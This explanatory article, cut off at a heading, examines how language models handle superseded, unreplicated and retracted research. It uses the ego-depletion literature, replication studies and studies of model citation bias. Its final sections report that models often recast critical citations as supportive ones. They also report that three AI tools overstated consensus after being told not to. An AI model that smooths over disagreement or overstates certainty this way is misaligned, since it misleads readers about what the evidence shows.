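# How language models weigh old, superseded or unreplicated research when summarizing a field

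## What should a summary do with old, overturned or unreplicated findings?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and writes new text in reply to a question. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products built on such models. People use them to learn what a field of research has found, such as whether a supplement works, which treatment did best in trials, or what psychologists know about willpower. The scientific literature that these answers summarize includes results that have stood for a century, results that later work overturned, results that nobody has checked, and papers that journals have withdrawn. People often call all of these "outdated research", but a summary should treat them differently.

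### Four conditions of a finding

Many old findings are sound, and age alone is no evidence against a result. Sometimes the older work is the better guide. In the essay *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, Inzlicht, a psychologist who spent years studying self-control, argues that researchers in the 2000s went wrong partly because they ignored a literature on fatigue more than a century old. Age is still a reason to look for later work, since other people have had more time to test the claim.

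A superseded finding is a conclusion that was reasonable given the evidence at the time but has since been changed by later evidence. We should believe the newer conclusion. The older papers don't necessarily contain mistakes, and their data may still be part of the larger body of evidence that changed the answer.

"Not replicated" can mean that nobody has tried to replicate a finding or that someone has tried and failed, and a reader should keep the two apart. A replication tests a published claim again with new data, and it fails when the result does not reappear by a stated criterion. If nobody has tried, the reader can judge the finding only by the strength of the original study and the base rate, meaning how often findings of that kind hold up. A failed replication is evidence against the claim, and how much it should lower belief depends on the size of the new test and how well it captured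 the original idea.

Retraction is a journal's formal notice that a published paper should no longer be relied on, because of error, misconduct or another fault. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, says the purpose is to correct the literature rather than punish anyone, and counts honest error among the causes. If the evidence is inconclusive, an editor can publish an expression of concern instead. Corrections are reserved for small errors that leave the conclusions standing, according to Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*. A retracted paper should lend no support to its claim, but the claim may still be true on other evidence. Retraction has become a weaker sign that a claim is false since COPE revised its guidance in 2025. Journals should now also retract papers whose authorship nobody can verify, according to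 Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. Unverifiable authorship is a reason to distrust a paper, but it is little evidence that the paper's claim is false.

Of the four conditions, only retraction is officially marked on the paper itself. A paper whose finding failed to replicate or was superseded by later evidence stays in its journal exactly as it first appeared. Information about the failed replication or the newer evidence is available to readers and models only in other documents.

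### Ego depletion, a finding with a history

In 1998 four psychologists proposed that self-control runs down with use. In the first experiment in *Ego depletion* (Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues, 1998), some participants had to eat radishes while chocolates and fresh cookies lay beside them, others could eat the chocolates, and a third group saw no food. Participants believed they were in a study of taste, according to *Ego Depletion*, an open textbook chapter by Baumgart and Rahal. All three groups then worked on puzzles that, unknown to them, had no solution, and the radish group gave up sooner. Baumeister and colleagues concluded that resisting the chocolate had used up some of a limited inner resource, and they named the resulting state ego depletion.

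Hundreds of supportive studies followed. In 2010 Martin Hagger and three co-authors pooled the numerical results of 198 experiments from 83 studies in a meta-analysis, *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control*. The average effect was d = 0.62, which means the two groups' averages differed by 0.62 standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, the average depleted participant does worse than about 73% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if depletion had no effect.

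Hagger (2021), in *Developing an open science 'mindset'*, recalls that the team's own laboratory had already had trouble producing the effect, and that they assumed the fault was theirs. They had also pooled only published studies, because they took peer review as a sign of quality. But journals and authors prefer positive results, so a pool of published studies can omit many failures. Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, statistically corrected the same data for this bias and found an effect indistinguishable from zero. Such corrections are debatable, and defenders of the effect challenged them. In *How to Make Nothing Out of Something*, they replied to a later re-analysis that also included unpublished studies, noting that the critics' own broadest estimate was still 0.43 before correction.

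New data were a better way to settle the question. In *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues had 23 laboratories run the same procedure, with predictions filed in advance. The effect was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15, so the data were compatible with no effect but not with anything like 0.62. Hagger changed his mind about the effect, but Roy Baumeister did not. In his 2025 essay *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, he still objects that the computer task was a stripped-down version of the original and too brief to tire anyone. Discover's *The End of Ego-Depletion Theory?* conceded at the time that the task was less common than others, but doubted that Baumeister would have questioned it if the result had been positive.

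The next large test, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021), answered part of that objection. Two proponents of the theory led it, and specialists in the field helped choose tasks that represented the idea well. The planned analysis gave d = 0.06, and the data were four times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of about 0.30. But the planned exclusions removed 30% of participants, and with everyone included, a very small effect of 0.08 was statistically significant. So whether this replication "failed" depends a little on the criterion. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (Dang, Barker and colleagues, 2021) used another pair of tasks and found a small, statistically significant effect.

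Later, *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the usual few minutes of effort with 30 to 40 minutes of a demanding exercise in which people must look away from a cue that draws the eye. Surprisingly, performance on a second task fell by a third of a standard deviation, and the size of the drop barely varied between sites.

| Evidence | Scale | Participants | Effect (d) |
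|---|---|---|---|
| *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* | 198 published experiments | 10,782 | 0.62 |
| Hagger and colleagues, 2016 | 23 laboratories | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 36 laboratories | 3,531 before exclusions | 0.06; 0.08 with no exclusions |
| Dang and colleagues, 2021 | 12 laboratories | 1,775 | 0.10; 0.16 without likely random responders |
| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | 14 samples | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 |

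Baumeister thinks the 2025 result should settle the debate in the theory's favour. Inzlicht also finds the result convincing, but argues that an effect that needs more than half an hour of hard mental work looks like ordinary fatigue and does not support the many older studies that used brief tasks. Inzlicht has the stronger argument about the older studies, because a strong effect after 40 minutes is no evidence for one after five. There is still little evidence on what long effort does. *Self-Control Following Prior Exertion* (Mlynski, Roth and colleagues, 2025) found no drop in performance, even though questionnaires and blood pressure both indicated that the first block of tasks had been hard work. This is only weak evidence against Baumeister's claim that failures to find the effect nearly always come from not tiring people enough, because the key comparison involved about 85 people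 and Inzlicht estimates that detecting the 2025 effect takes about 320.

### Two summaries of one record

Suppose someone asks a model whether using self-control makes it weaker. An answer drawn from the literature up to 2010 might run:

> Self-control relies on a limited resource. Using it on one task impairs performance on the next, and a meta-analysis of 83 studies confirmed the effect.

The studies are real and so is the meta-analysis. A reader who checked the references would find nothing amiss. An answer drawn from the whole record would be only a little longer:

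> Early studies reported that brief acts of self-control weaken later ones, an effect called ego depletion. Large multi-laboratory tests in 2016 and 2021 found effects very small or indistinguishable from zero. A 2025 test with 30 to 40 minutes of hard effort found a moderate effect, but psychologists disagree about whether this is ego depletion or plain fatigue.

The second answer reports the early work, gives the later tests due weight, and treats short and long efforts as separate questions because the evidence on them differs.

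Human authors produce both kinds. *How does ego-depletion affect the reemployment intention of county public sector retirees?* presents the single limited pool of self-control as settled background. The introduction to *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* covers the early support, the corrected meta-analyses and the conflicting large tests in a few sentences. Recent reviews are not always balanced either. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), which Baumeister co-wrote, describes the replicability of ego depletion as "well established", although the three large tests in the table had by then produced effects of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.10. A model that simply preferred the newest review would have adopted that conclusion.

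### How an outdated finding enters an answer

A model can produce either summary in two ways. The first is from stored knowledge, which is what it can state without looking anything up. During training, the model adjusts billions of internal numbers to predict its training text better. This gives it tendencies to continue text in certain ways, which reflect what the training text contained and how often. It has no separate record of each paper that someone could mark "superseded".

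A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A model with a June 2025 cutoff could not have been trained on the test that Dang and colleagues published that September. Results from just before the cutoff are barely better represented, because few other writers have had time to discuss them. Even when later tests appeared well before the cutoff, the original claim may be more common in the training text. University research pages list 3,928 citations for the 1998 paper, 110 for the 2021 test by Dang and colleagues and 5 for their 2025 test. Much of that gap exists because the 1998 paper has had longer to be cited, but a model trained on the citing papers would still be exposed to the original claim far more often than to the later tests.

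The second route is retrieval, in which software searches for documents and gives them to the model before it answers. Retrieval can find documents published after the cutoff, and it gives the reader sources to check. But it can also miss research that overturns earlier findings. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) imagines an automated research system that has to propose ways of improving self-control. Search tools rank documents by their resemblance to the query, and a query phrased in terms of ego depletion resembles the abstracts of papers that support it. If the search returns those papers and misses the replications, the model will write a coherent, well-referenced but outdated proposal, even if no component hallucinates.

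This is a thought experiment that did not test any model. Chauhan calls ego depletion a "known-falsified" hypothesis because of the 2016 replication, but the 2025 result makes that label too strong, at least for long efforts. A summary that relies on a failed replication can become outdated as easily as one that relies on the original finding.

Retrieval can also find the right paper but miss what happened to it later. For example, a copy on an author's website may not mention a retraction that the journal issued years afterward. A model also interprets search results using what it learned in training.

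### Putting a number on confidence

A summary tells readers how sure to be as well as what researchers found. "Research shows that willpower runs out" and "some early studies suggested that willpower runs out" can cite the same papers and leave readers with very different beliefs. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements turn out true. A forecaster who assigns 80% confidence to each of a hundred claims is well calibrated at that level if about eighty prove correct.

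Researchers often score probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the claim held and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better. If five out of ten findings later replicate, a model that gives every finding a 90% chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 on each one that replicates and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 on each one that doesn't, an average of 0.41. A model that answers 50% every time, using no information about the individual studies, does better, because it scores 0.25 whatever happens.

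The 50% model is perfectly calibrated here, since half the findings replicated, but it is useless for telling good findings from bad. Suppose a third model gives 80% to five of the findings, four of which replicate, and 20% to the other five, one of which replicates. Eight of its ten guesses are on the right side of 50%, with a squared error of 0.04 each, and two are on the wrong side, with a squared error of 0.64 each, so the average is 0.16. This model is also calibrated, and it helps tell good findings from bad. The Brier score rewards both qualities, which makes it a handy single figure, but a reader cannot tell from a poor score alone which quality was lacking.

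### Three ways to fail

A model that gives the outdated answer about willpower could have made any of three errors. It may have chosen the wrong papers, using the 1998 experiment and the 2010 meta-analysis but not the multi-laboratory tests. It may have cited a study that looked suitable without accounting for the journal's retraction of it or a later failed test of the same claim. Or it may have used the whole record, including the replications, and still stated the conclusion too confidently.

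Each problem needs a different test. To detect poor selection, a researcher can compare the model's reference list with the available literature. To check whether the model notices a paper's status, they can give it a retracted paper and see whether it mentions the retraction. To detect overconfidence, they have to compare the strength of the model's claims with what later proved true. The remedies also differ. A better search engine might find the 2016 replication for the model, but the model could still open its answer with "research shows".

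## How reliable is the published record that models learn from?

Whether "research shows" is too strong a phrase depends on how often published findings hold up. A model that overlooks failed replications and retractions may just be repeating omissions in the papers it learned from. Several teams have measured how reliable published research is and how researchers cite it, mostly in psychology and neighbouring fields.

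### About half of the tested papers replicated

The most recent large test comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence). DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded this programme to find out how well people and machines can judge which research claims will hold up. The organizers drew 3,900 papers at random from 62 journals in psychology, economics, education and other social and behavioural sciences, balancing the sample by journal and by year from 2009 to 2018. They made 1,500 of these eligible for replication. Teams then took on papers they had the skills and resources to test, so the selection was no longer random. They started on 198 papers and finished 164, and psychology's share rose from 24% to 35% in the process.

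*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports the results. Before starting, each team wrote a plan, sent it to reviewers and registered it. The reviewers included an original author if one agreed. For 98 papers the teams collected new data, and for the other 66 they found existing data that the original authors had not used.

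A replication usually counts as successful if it finds a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. By that criterion, 49.3% of the papers replicated (95% confidence interval 43.8% to 54.7%). Another 40.4% showed no significant effect, and 9.7% showed a significant effect with a different pattern from the original. Success rates ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but only 13 education papers had completed replications, and differences of this size between fields could easily be due to chance.

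Tyner and colleagues applied twelve other criteria, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The rate was lowest when success meant that the original effect lay inside the replication's confidence interval, a test that a replication fails if it finds a real but much smaller effect. It was highest when success meant that the pooled original and replication gave a significant result, so a strong original could make up for a weak replication. A summary that reports "half of findings fail to replicate" should therefore state the criterion. More claims replicate when the criterion is whether there is any effect than when it is whether the effect is as large as the paper reported.

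The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarizes other parts of SCORE, in which teams tested papers by going back to the original data rather than collecting new data. When they repeated the original analysis for 143 papers, they got precisely the published result 54% of the time and at least approximately that result 74% of the time. For each of another 100 papers, at least five independent analysts chose their own reasonable ways to analyse the same data, and 74% of their analyses led to the original conclusion.

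All these figures cover quantitative, positive claims in fairly prominent social science journals, and none cover physics. Many of the journals have since tightened their rules on sharing data and code, so newer papers may be more reliable.

### Why effects shrink on a second test

Tyner and colleagues measured effect sizes with Pearson's r, a correlation that is 0 when two variables are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. The median r was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one variable that is associated with the other, and that share fell from about 6% to about 1%.

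Some of this drop would happen even if every original researcher had done flawless work. Suppose the true correlation is 0.10, and many teams each test it on 206 people, the median sample size in the original studies. Their estimates will vary by chance, and about three teams in ten will get one of at least 0.14, roughly the minimum for statistical significance. If only those teams publish, the average published effect will be about 0.18. Anyone who repeats one of the published studies should expect 0.10, a fall of nearly half. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The exaggeration is worse in smaller studies. With 100 people per study, the average published effect would be about 0.25.

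SCORE tested only positive results, so some shrinkage of this kind was inevitable. But its own selection can't have been very severe, because it excluded only about a tenth of published results. When Tyner and colleagues extracted every relevant result from a subsample of 200 papers, 89.6% were significant. If selection explains much of the shrinkage, most of it happened earlier, when authors chose which results to report and journals chose which papers to accept. Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2026) add in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence* that shrinkage can also arise when researchers try several analyses and report the one with the largest effect, sometimes without intending to mislead anyone.

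A 50% replication rate doesn't mean that half of the original claims were false. The website Replication Index sets out two extreme readings. In the optimistic one, most of the original effects were real but smaller than reported, and many replications failed to detect them. In the pessimistic one, many of the original effects never existed, and the replications detected nearly all the real ones. The SCORE replications had a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, but the true effects may be much smaller. A replication with 545 participants, the SCORE median, would detect a true correlation of 0.10 only about two times in three. So some of the failed replications probably missed real effects, though nobody can say how many.

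Even so, one good replication should shift a reader's beliefs a lot. Holzmeister and colleagues cite an estimate from an earlier psychology project that a typical hypothesis had a 56% chance of being true before the replication, 98% after a success and 6% after a failure. Those numbers depend on assumptions about how plausible the hypotheses were initially. Tyner and colleagues also warn against treating any single failed replication as proof that the original was wrong.

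### Do researchers take notice of failed replications?

Researchers who take a failed replication seriously would presumably cite the original paper less, or at least mention the failure when citing it. In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) found some evidence that citations fall. For 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate, they used each paper's citations before the failure to estimate how many it would otherwise have received afterwards. The papers averaged 20.8 citations a year after the failure, 14% below the expected 24.1. The gap widened over time, which Connor attributed to news of the failures spreading slowly (*Papers that fail to replicate 'less likely to be cited'*, Times Higher Education, 2023).

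Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, compared citations of 80 papers from three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and the journals Nature and Science. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated, and the gap did not change significantly after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations of the failed papers acknowledged the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that reviewers may accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, but they can't test that explanation with their data.

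*Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) examined citations of four psychological effects that large multi-laboratory studies had failed to reproduce, with samples 23 to 211 times the size of the originals. The researchers read the passages in which articles cited the original studies. For ego depletion, 79% of the sampled articles citing the 1998 radish experiment in 2015, the year before the 23-laboratory replication, cited it favourably. From 2017 to 2019 the figure was 77%, and only about one in five mentioned the replication. The response was somewhat better for facial feedback, the idea that smiling makes things seem funnier. Favourable citations fell from 88% to 78%, and by 2019, 41% of citing articles also cited the replication.

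Citing a study favourably after a failed replication can be reasonable. Baumeister objected to the 2016 test, and the 2025 result with longer tasks gave the theory some support. But readers can weigh such objections only if the citing author mentions the replication. Across the four cases, Hardwicke and colleagues found 60 instances in which authors cited both studies and still sided with the original. They gave a reason in only about half of these, usually that the replication had used a different method.

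The table adds *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (von Hippel, 2022), which followed 98 articles from a single large replication project.

| Study | Original papers | Compared with | Citations after a failed replication | Later citing articles that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 228 in psychology, all failed | The same papers before the failure | Down 14%, more with time | Not measured |
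| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | 80 in psychology, economics and general science | Papers that replicated | No significant change | 12% acknowledge the failure |
| von Hippel | 98 in psychology | Papers that replicated | Down 5% to 9%, not distinguishable from zero | Under 3% cite the replication |
| Hardwicke and colleagues | 5 papers on four effects | The same papers before the failure, and other articles from the same journal and year | Little change in most cases | About 20% for ego depletion, 41% for facial feedback by 2019 |

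The studies disagree less than their titles suggest about whether citations fall after a failed replication. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy collected their counts in March 2020, less than two years after the last of their three replication projects came out, while Clark and colleagues had data to the end of 2022 and found that the decline grows with time. But Clark and colleagues had no comparison group, so if psychologists were losing faith in small studies generally, the resulting drop in citations would look like an effect of the failed replications. A comparison with papers that replicated successfully removes that problem, but with 80 or 98 papers it can easily miss a modest decline. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (Schafmeister, 2021), which used 95 replications from the same project as von Hippel, also found little sign that citations adjusted. A small, slow decline fits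 all of these results. A firmer estimate should eventually come from a study presented in the conference talk *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (2026), whose co-authors include Wallrich and Röseler. The study draws on a library of over 1,000 replications and uses matched control papers.

Studies also disagree about whether unreliable papers attract more citations. In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's data, the difference in citations was largest for Nature and Science, and among the psychology papers alone it was small and not significant. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, used 190 replications and found that citation counts were a weak and inconsistent guide to quality. Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*, found no relation between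 a paper's citations and its replicability. The safest conclusion is that a high citation count is poor evidence of reliability, which doesn't mean readers should distrust famous papers more than obscure ones.

There is little disagreement that most authors who cite a finding that failed to replicate don't tell their readers about the failure, whatever happens to the number of citations. This is the most important point for a summary. Some of these authors probably don't know about the failure. According to *FLoRA-Notify*, the plan for a trial that will alert authors to replications of work they cite, search tools don't consistently link replications to the original studies.

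### Retracted papers stay in circulation

Researchers who cite retracted papers rarely mention the retraction, even though the journal's formal notice should make it easier to spot. Hsiao and Schneider examined citations in PubMed Central, a large free archive of biomedical papers, and found that only 5.4% of those made after a retraction acknowledged it, as Enago's *Why Retractions Don't Reach the Papers That Cite Them* reports.

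Researchers can go on citing a paper for years after it is retracted. In 2005 a paper reported that omega-3 fatty acids reduced signs of inflammation in patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting lung condition. The journal retracted it in 2008 because the trial data were falsified. Jodi Schneider, who studies how researchers use information, found that researchers were still citing the trial 11 years after the retraction, according to *Retracted scientific paper persists in new citations, study finds* (2021). Of the 112 post-retraction citations whose context Schneider could examine, 96% did not mention the retraction, Lab Manager reports. Some of the citing papers used the trial to support giving patients omega-3. Another 2,542 citations were to papers that had cited the trial, and someone reading those indirect citations might never see the retracted paper's title.

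Retractions may still reduce how often people cite a paper. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy point to earlier research that found a significant drop, though The Scientist notes that it has been hard to separate the effect of a notice from the normal decline in citations as papers age. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* (2026) describes a recent study in which notices made no difference to citation rates. In 2019, the researchers reported 172 papers from one disputed body of clinical research to the journals, citing irregular data and other problems, and they later examined the papers that journals had marked.

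Even specialist databases differ in which papers they list as retracted. Enago reports that of 49,924 publications listed as retracted in at least one of four major databases, only 3% were listed as retracted in all four. Haohan Shi and colleagues at Northwestern University found 1,181 citations of retracted papers on Wikipedia, only a little over a quarter of which explicitly noted the retraction. When editors corrected a citation that predated the retraction, the median delay was 3.68 years, according to Retraction Watch.

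### What a faithful copy would get wrong

If a model reproduced this literature perfectly, with claims stated as confidently and problems mentioned as often as in the original papers, it would be badly overconfident. It would be much like the earlier forecaster who gave every finding a 90% chance of replicating when half did, and who scored worse than someone who always answered 50%.

The model would also overstate the size of effects. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.25 means that the average member of the higher group scores above about 70% of the lower group. With a correlation of 0.10, the figure is about 58%. A reader deciding whether a teaching method or a therapy is worth the trouble could reasonably choose differently depending on which figure they were given, even though the effect is in the same direction.

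Training on more recent text would not necessarily help. From 2017 to 2019, about four in five articles that cited the original ego depletion experiment left out the large replication. Authors were still citing the omega-3 trial a decade after its retraction.

A model would be just as wrong to correct for these problems by doubting every finding equally. About half of the SCORE papers did replicate by the usual criterion, and people who study the claims can forecast the outcomes with reasonable accuracy, so doubting every finding equally would discard useful information.

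These figures also set a low bar for comparing models with people. A model that mentioned retractions 20% of the time would do so almost four times as often as the authors in PubMed Central, but most of its readers still wouldn't learn about the retractions. The comparison is a little unfair to the authors, because someone who asks a model what a field has found is asking for a review of the evidence, which an author citing a paper in passing hasn't promised.

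## Do models favour older and highly cited papers?

A summary can't report a failed replication if the model never uses the paper that describes it. Corrections are usually newer than the work they correct and, as with ego depletion, have far fewer citations, so a model that favoured highly cited papers would tend to leave them out. Citation bias is a tendency to cite such papers more often than a stated comparison, such as human authors' choices, would predict. Whether a reference list looks heavily biased or ordinary can depend on which comparison is used.

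### References from memory

Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, tested models without search, so every reference had to come from stored knowledge. They gave GPT-4 the openings of 166 machine learning papers that appeared online between March 2022 and October 2023, with anonymous placeholders in place of the citations, and asked which works belonged there. About 64% of GPT-4's suggestions matched a real paper. The median citation count of these matches was 1,326 higher than that of the works originally cited. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 produced similar results.

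GPT-4 chose somewhat older papers than the human writers did, and older papers have had longer to collect citations. But the citation gap remained when the researchers compared references from the same period, and also when they accounted for the journal or conference, number of authors and title length.

An effect of garbled references is harder to rule out. A famous paper's title appears many times in training data, so a model can reproduce it accurately. If the model gets an obscure paper's title wrong, the reference matches nothing and drops out of the comparison, which leaves mostly famous papers. The data show some sign of this, because where GPT-4 offered a reference that didn't exist, the work that the human author had cited there tended to have fewer citations.

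The same group tested GPT-4o on a much larger sample and partly dealt with this problem. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) sampled 10,000 papers from all fields, published between 1999 and 2021. They gave GPT-4o each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked it to suggest as many references as the paper contained. About 43% of its suggestions matched a real publication. Of those, roughly 90% were among the most-cited 10% of publications from their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the top-1% share among the human authors' references.

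To make the comparison fairer, Algaba and colleagues trimmed the human reference lists. If GPT-4o produced 12 real references for a paper that had 30, they compared those 12 with the 12 most-cited works in the paper's own list. GPT-4o's references still had higher citation counts overall, but the difference was not statistically significant in history, philosophy, geography, geology or medicine. The philosophy result means little because the sample contained only 15 philosophy papers. Medicine was one of the largest fields, and the apparent bias there may come largely from the loss of garbled references.

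GPT-4o's suggestions suited the papers' topics about as well as the human references did. But only 9% of the suggested works that exist appeared in the paper's own reference list, and GPT-4o suggested 29% of them for more than one paper. Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, also studied GPT-4o's lists for 10,000 papers. The works in these lists cited one another in much the same pattern as the works in human lists, but their content still differed enough to distinguish GPT-4o's lists from human ones.

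### Popular compared with what?

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, audited ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick. The main aim was to count fabricated references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Among the real references, the median citation count ranged from 359 for Kimi K2.5 to 1,132 for GPT-5 nano, compared with 50 to 100 for the median paper in these fields.

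A field's median citation count is a poor baseline for judging the models, and it makes them look enormously biased. Any reference list, whoever writes it, consists of papers that somebody chose to cite, and most of these are well above the median. Imagine a field of ten papers, nine with 20 citations each and one with 820. The median paper has 20 citations, but 820 of the field's 1,000 citations go to the popular paper, so a typical reference by a human author points to a paper with 820 citations.

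The effect is large with less extreme numbers too. Suppose citation counts follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a median of 75 and about two-thirds of papers between 23 and 250. The median reference then cites a paper with e^(σ²) times the field's median citation count, where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the counts. Here σ is 1.2, so the factor is about 4.2 and the median reference cites a paper with about 316 citations. That is close to the figure for Kimi K2.5, even though authors in this imaginary field have no bias beyond the ordinary habits that made some papers popular.

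The wording of the requests may also have raised the counts. Naser asked models for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references, so a model that gave famous papers was doing what it was asked.

Naser's figures are more informative about differences between models, because every model received the same requests. The median citation count rose from 743 for GPT-4o mini to 1,036 for GPT-5 mini, but fell from 743 for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 362 for Haiku 4.5, so newer models did not consistently choose less popular papers. The two GPT-5 models had the highest medians and the lowest rates of fabricated references. The loss of garbled references can't explain this pattern, because it should raise the medians most for the models that garble most. A more likely explanation is that a model makes fewer mistakes when it cites only papers that were mentioned often in its training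 data.

### One missing citation at a time

A better comparison is between the papers a model cites and those a human author cited in the same place. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Citing Less Critically*, using 1,746 papers from three major language-processing conferences held in 2025. They removed nearly 64,000 citation sentences, one at a time, containing about 133,000 citations in total. Each time, a model saw the paper's title, venue and year, the section heading, the sentences before and after the gap, and the number of works the author had cited there. It then had to name that many real papers and write a replacement sentence.

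The experiment, published in September 2026, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek V3.2. Several of these models were old by then. In the main test, all six worked from stored knowledge.

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted every human and replacement sentence into one of three types. A supporting citation presents the work as evidence for the citing paper's claims or approach. A contrasting citation presents it as a rival method, a contradictory finding or a weaker result that the citing paper improves on. A mentioning citation only gives background. Gemini 3 Flash did not have the titles of the cited works, so it classified the sentences from their wording. Three people independently labelled 90 of the human sentences, and the model's label matched the majority label for 73% of them.

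Liu and colleagues then compared the models' citations with human citations of the same type. The difference in popularity was largest for supporting citations, where the models chose works with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the works people chose. The ratio was 4.5 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 3.6 for GPT-5.1. The difference was much smaller for contrasting citations, and two models chose less popular works than people did, with ratios of 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.78 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

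The human authors in this sample chose works with an average of 322 citations when contrasting, 583 when supporting and 670 when mentioning. A few very famous papers pull such averages up, but the averages still show that a field median of 50 to 100 citations can be far below what human authors normally cite.

When citing work for contrast, the models cited papers that were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those human authors cited. The gap was smaller for other types of citation, partly because people use especially recent work for contrast. Their contrasting references were 2.25 years old on average, compared with about three years for the rest.

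These comparisons have two weaknesses. The figures on age and popularity compare all of a model's contrasting citations in a paper with all of the author's, which may be in different places, even though the human choice is known for every gap. The comparisons also leave out garbled references again. Between 40% and 82% of the models' references matched a database record, compared with 87% of the human ones. But DeepSeek V3.2 had both the highest match rate and the strongest lean towards popular work, so the missing references probably don't explain the main result.

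A model's knowledge cutoff could explain much of the age gap, because the human authors could read papers from late 2024 and early 2025 that were mostly too recent for the models' training data. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison using only cited works from before 2024, which could have been in the training data of all six models. The gap was still wider for contrasting citations than for the other types, by 0.4 to 1.0 years depending on the model, so the cutoff doesn't fully explain that difference. This check measures only the difference between citation types, so it doesn't show how much of the 1.6 to 3.3 years would remain if people and models had the same papers to choose from.

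### Models drop criticism

One of the papers states that language models fail to use "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others think, when they make decisions, and cites a 2024 study as evidence. In place of this sentence, GPT-5.1 wrote a more favourable one, stating that language models can show emergent abilities of this kind, and cited an older paper, published by Kosinski in 2023.

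Human authors used 19% of their citations for contrast, while the models used between 10.7% and 17.2%. When the human sentence was contrasting, the models kept that stance only 35% to 51% of the time and wrote a supporting sentence instead in 12% to 31% of cases. They changed a supporting sentence to a contrasting one in only 4% to 8% of cases. The difference was particularly clear in discussion sections, where authors commonly weigh their results against other people's. Human authors contrasted slightly more there than in the average section, and every model contrasted less.

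Limited context doesn't seem to fully explain the models' choices. They saw only one sentence on either side of each gap, which doesn't always reveal that the author was about to object. But a model that guessed the most common type would replace criticism with neutral mentions, which make up 60% of human citations. That wouldn't explain why five of the six models wrote more supporting citations than people did. When Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 the whole paragraph and the paper's abstract for 600 of the gaps, its share of contrasting citations rose only from 10.0% to 10.9%.

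The result also does not seem to come from a quirk of the labelling model. When DeepSeek V4 Flash labelled the citations instead, the models' share of contrasting citations was even lower, at 5% to 10%. On a small set of 77 gaps, the majority of three human readers labelled 26% of the original sentences as contrasting but only 18% of GPT-5.1's.

Live web search barely changed the tone. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a search tool for 599 gaps, chosen so that the human sentences were split equally among the three types. GPT-5.1 wrote contrasting sentences in 10.9% of cases without search and 10.2% with it. They reported only the tone for this test, so search may have changed the age or popularity of the papers it cited.

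This matters for failed replications, because an author who reports one is usually citing to contrast. But the percentages don't measure how often models omit failed replications, because much contrast in language processing consists of stating that a new method beats an old one. A field in which replications are common might give different results.

More recent models can also understate disagreement when given the whole literature. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) gave three AI tools all 102 articles from a human-written review of the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe. The tools were Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, and Google's NotebookLM running Gemini 3.5. The researchers told the tools not to call anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated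 it. All three still described areas of agreement with more confidence than the articles supported, and NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus".

### Do models prefer old papers or new ones?

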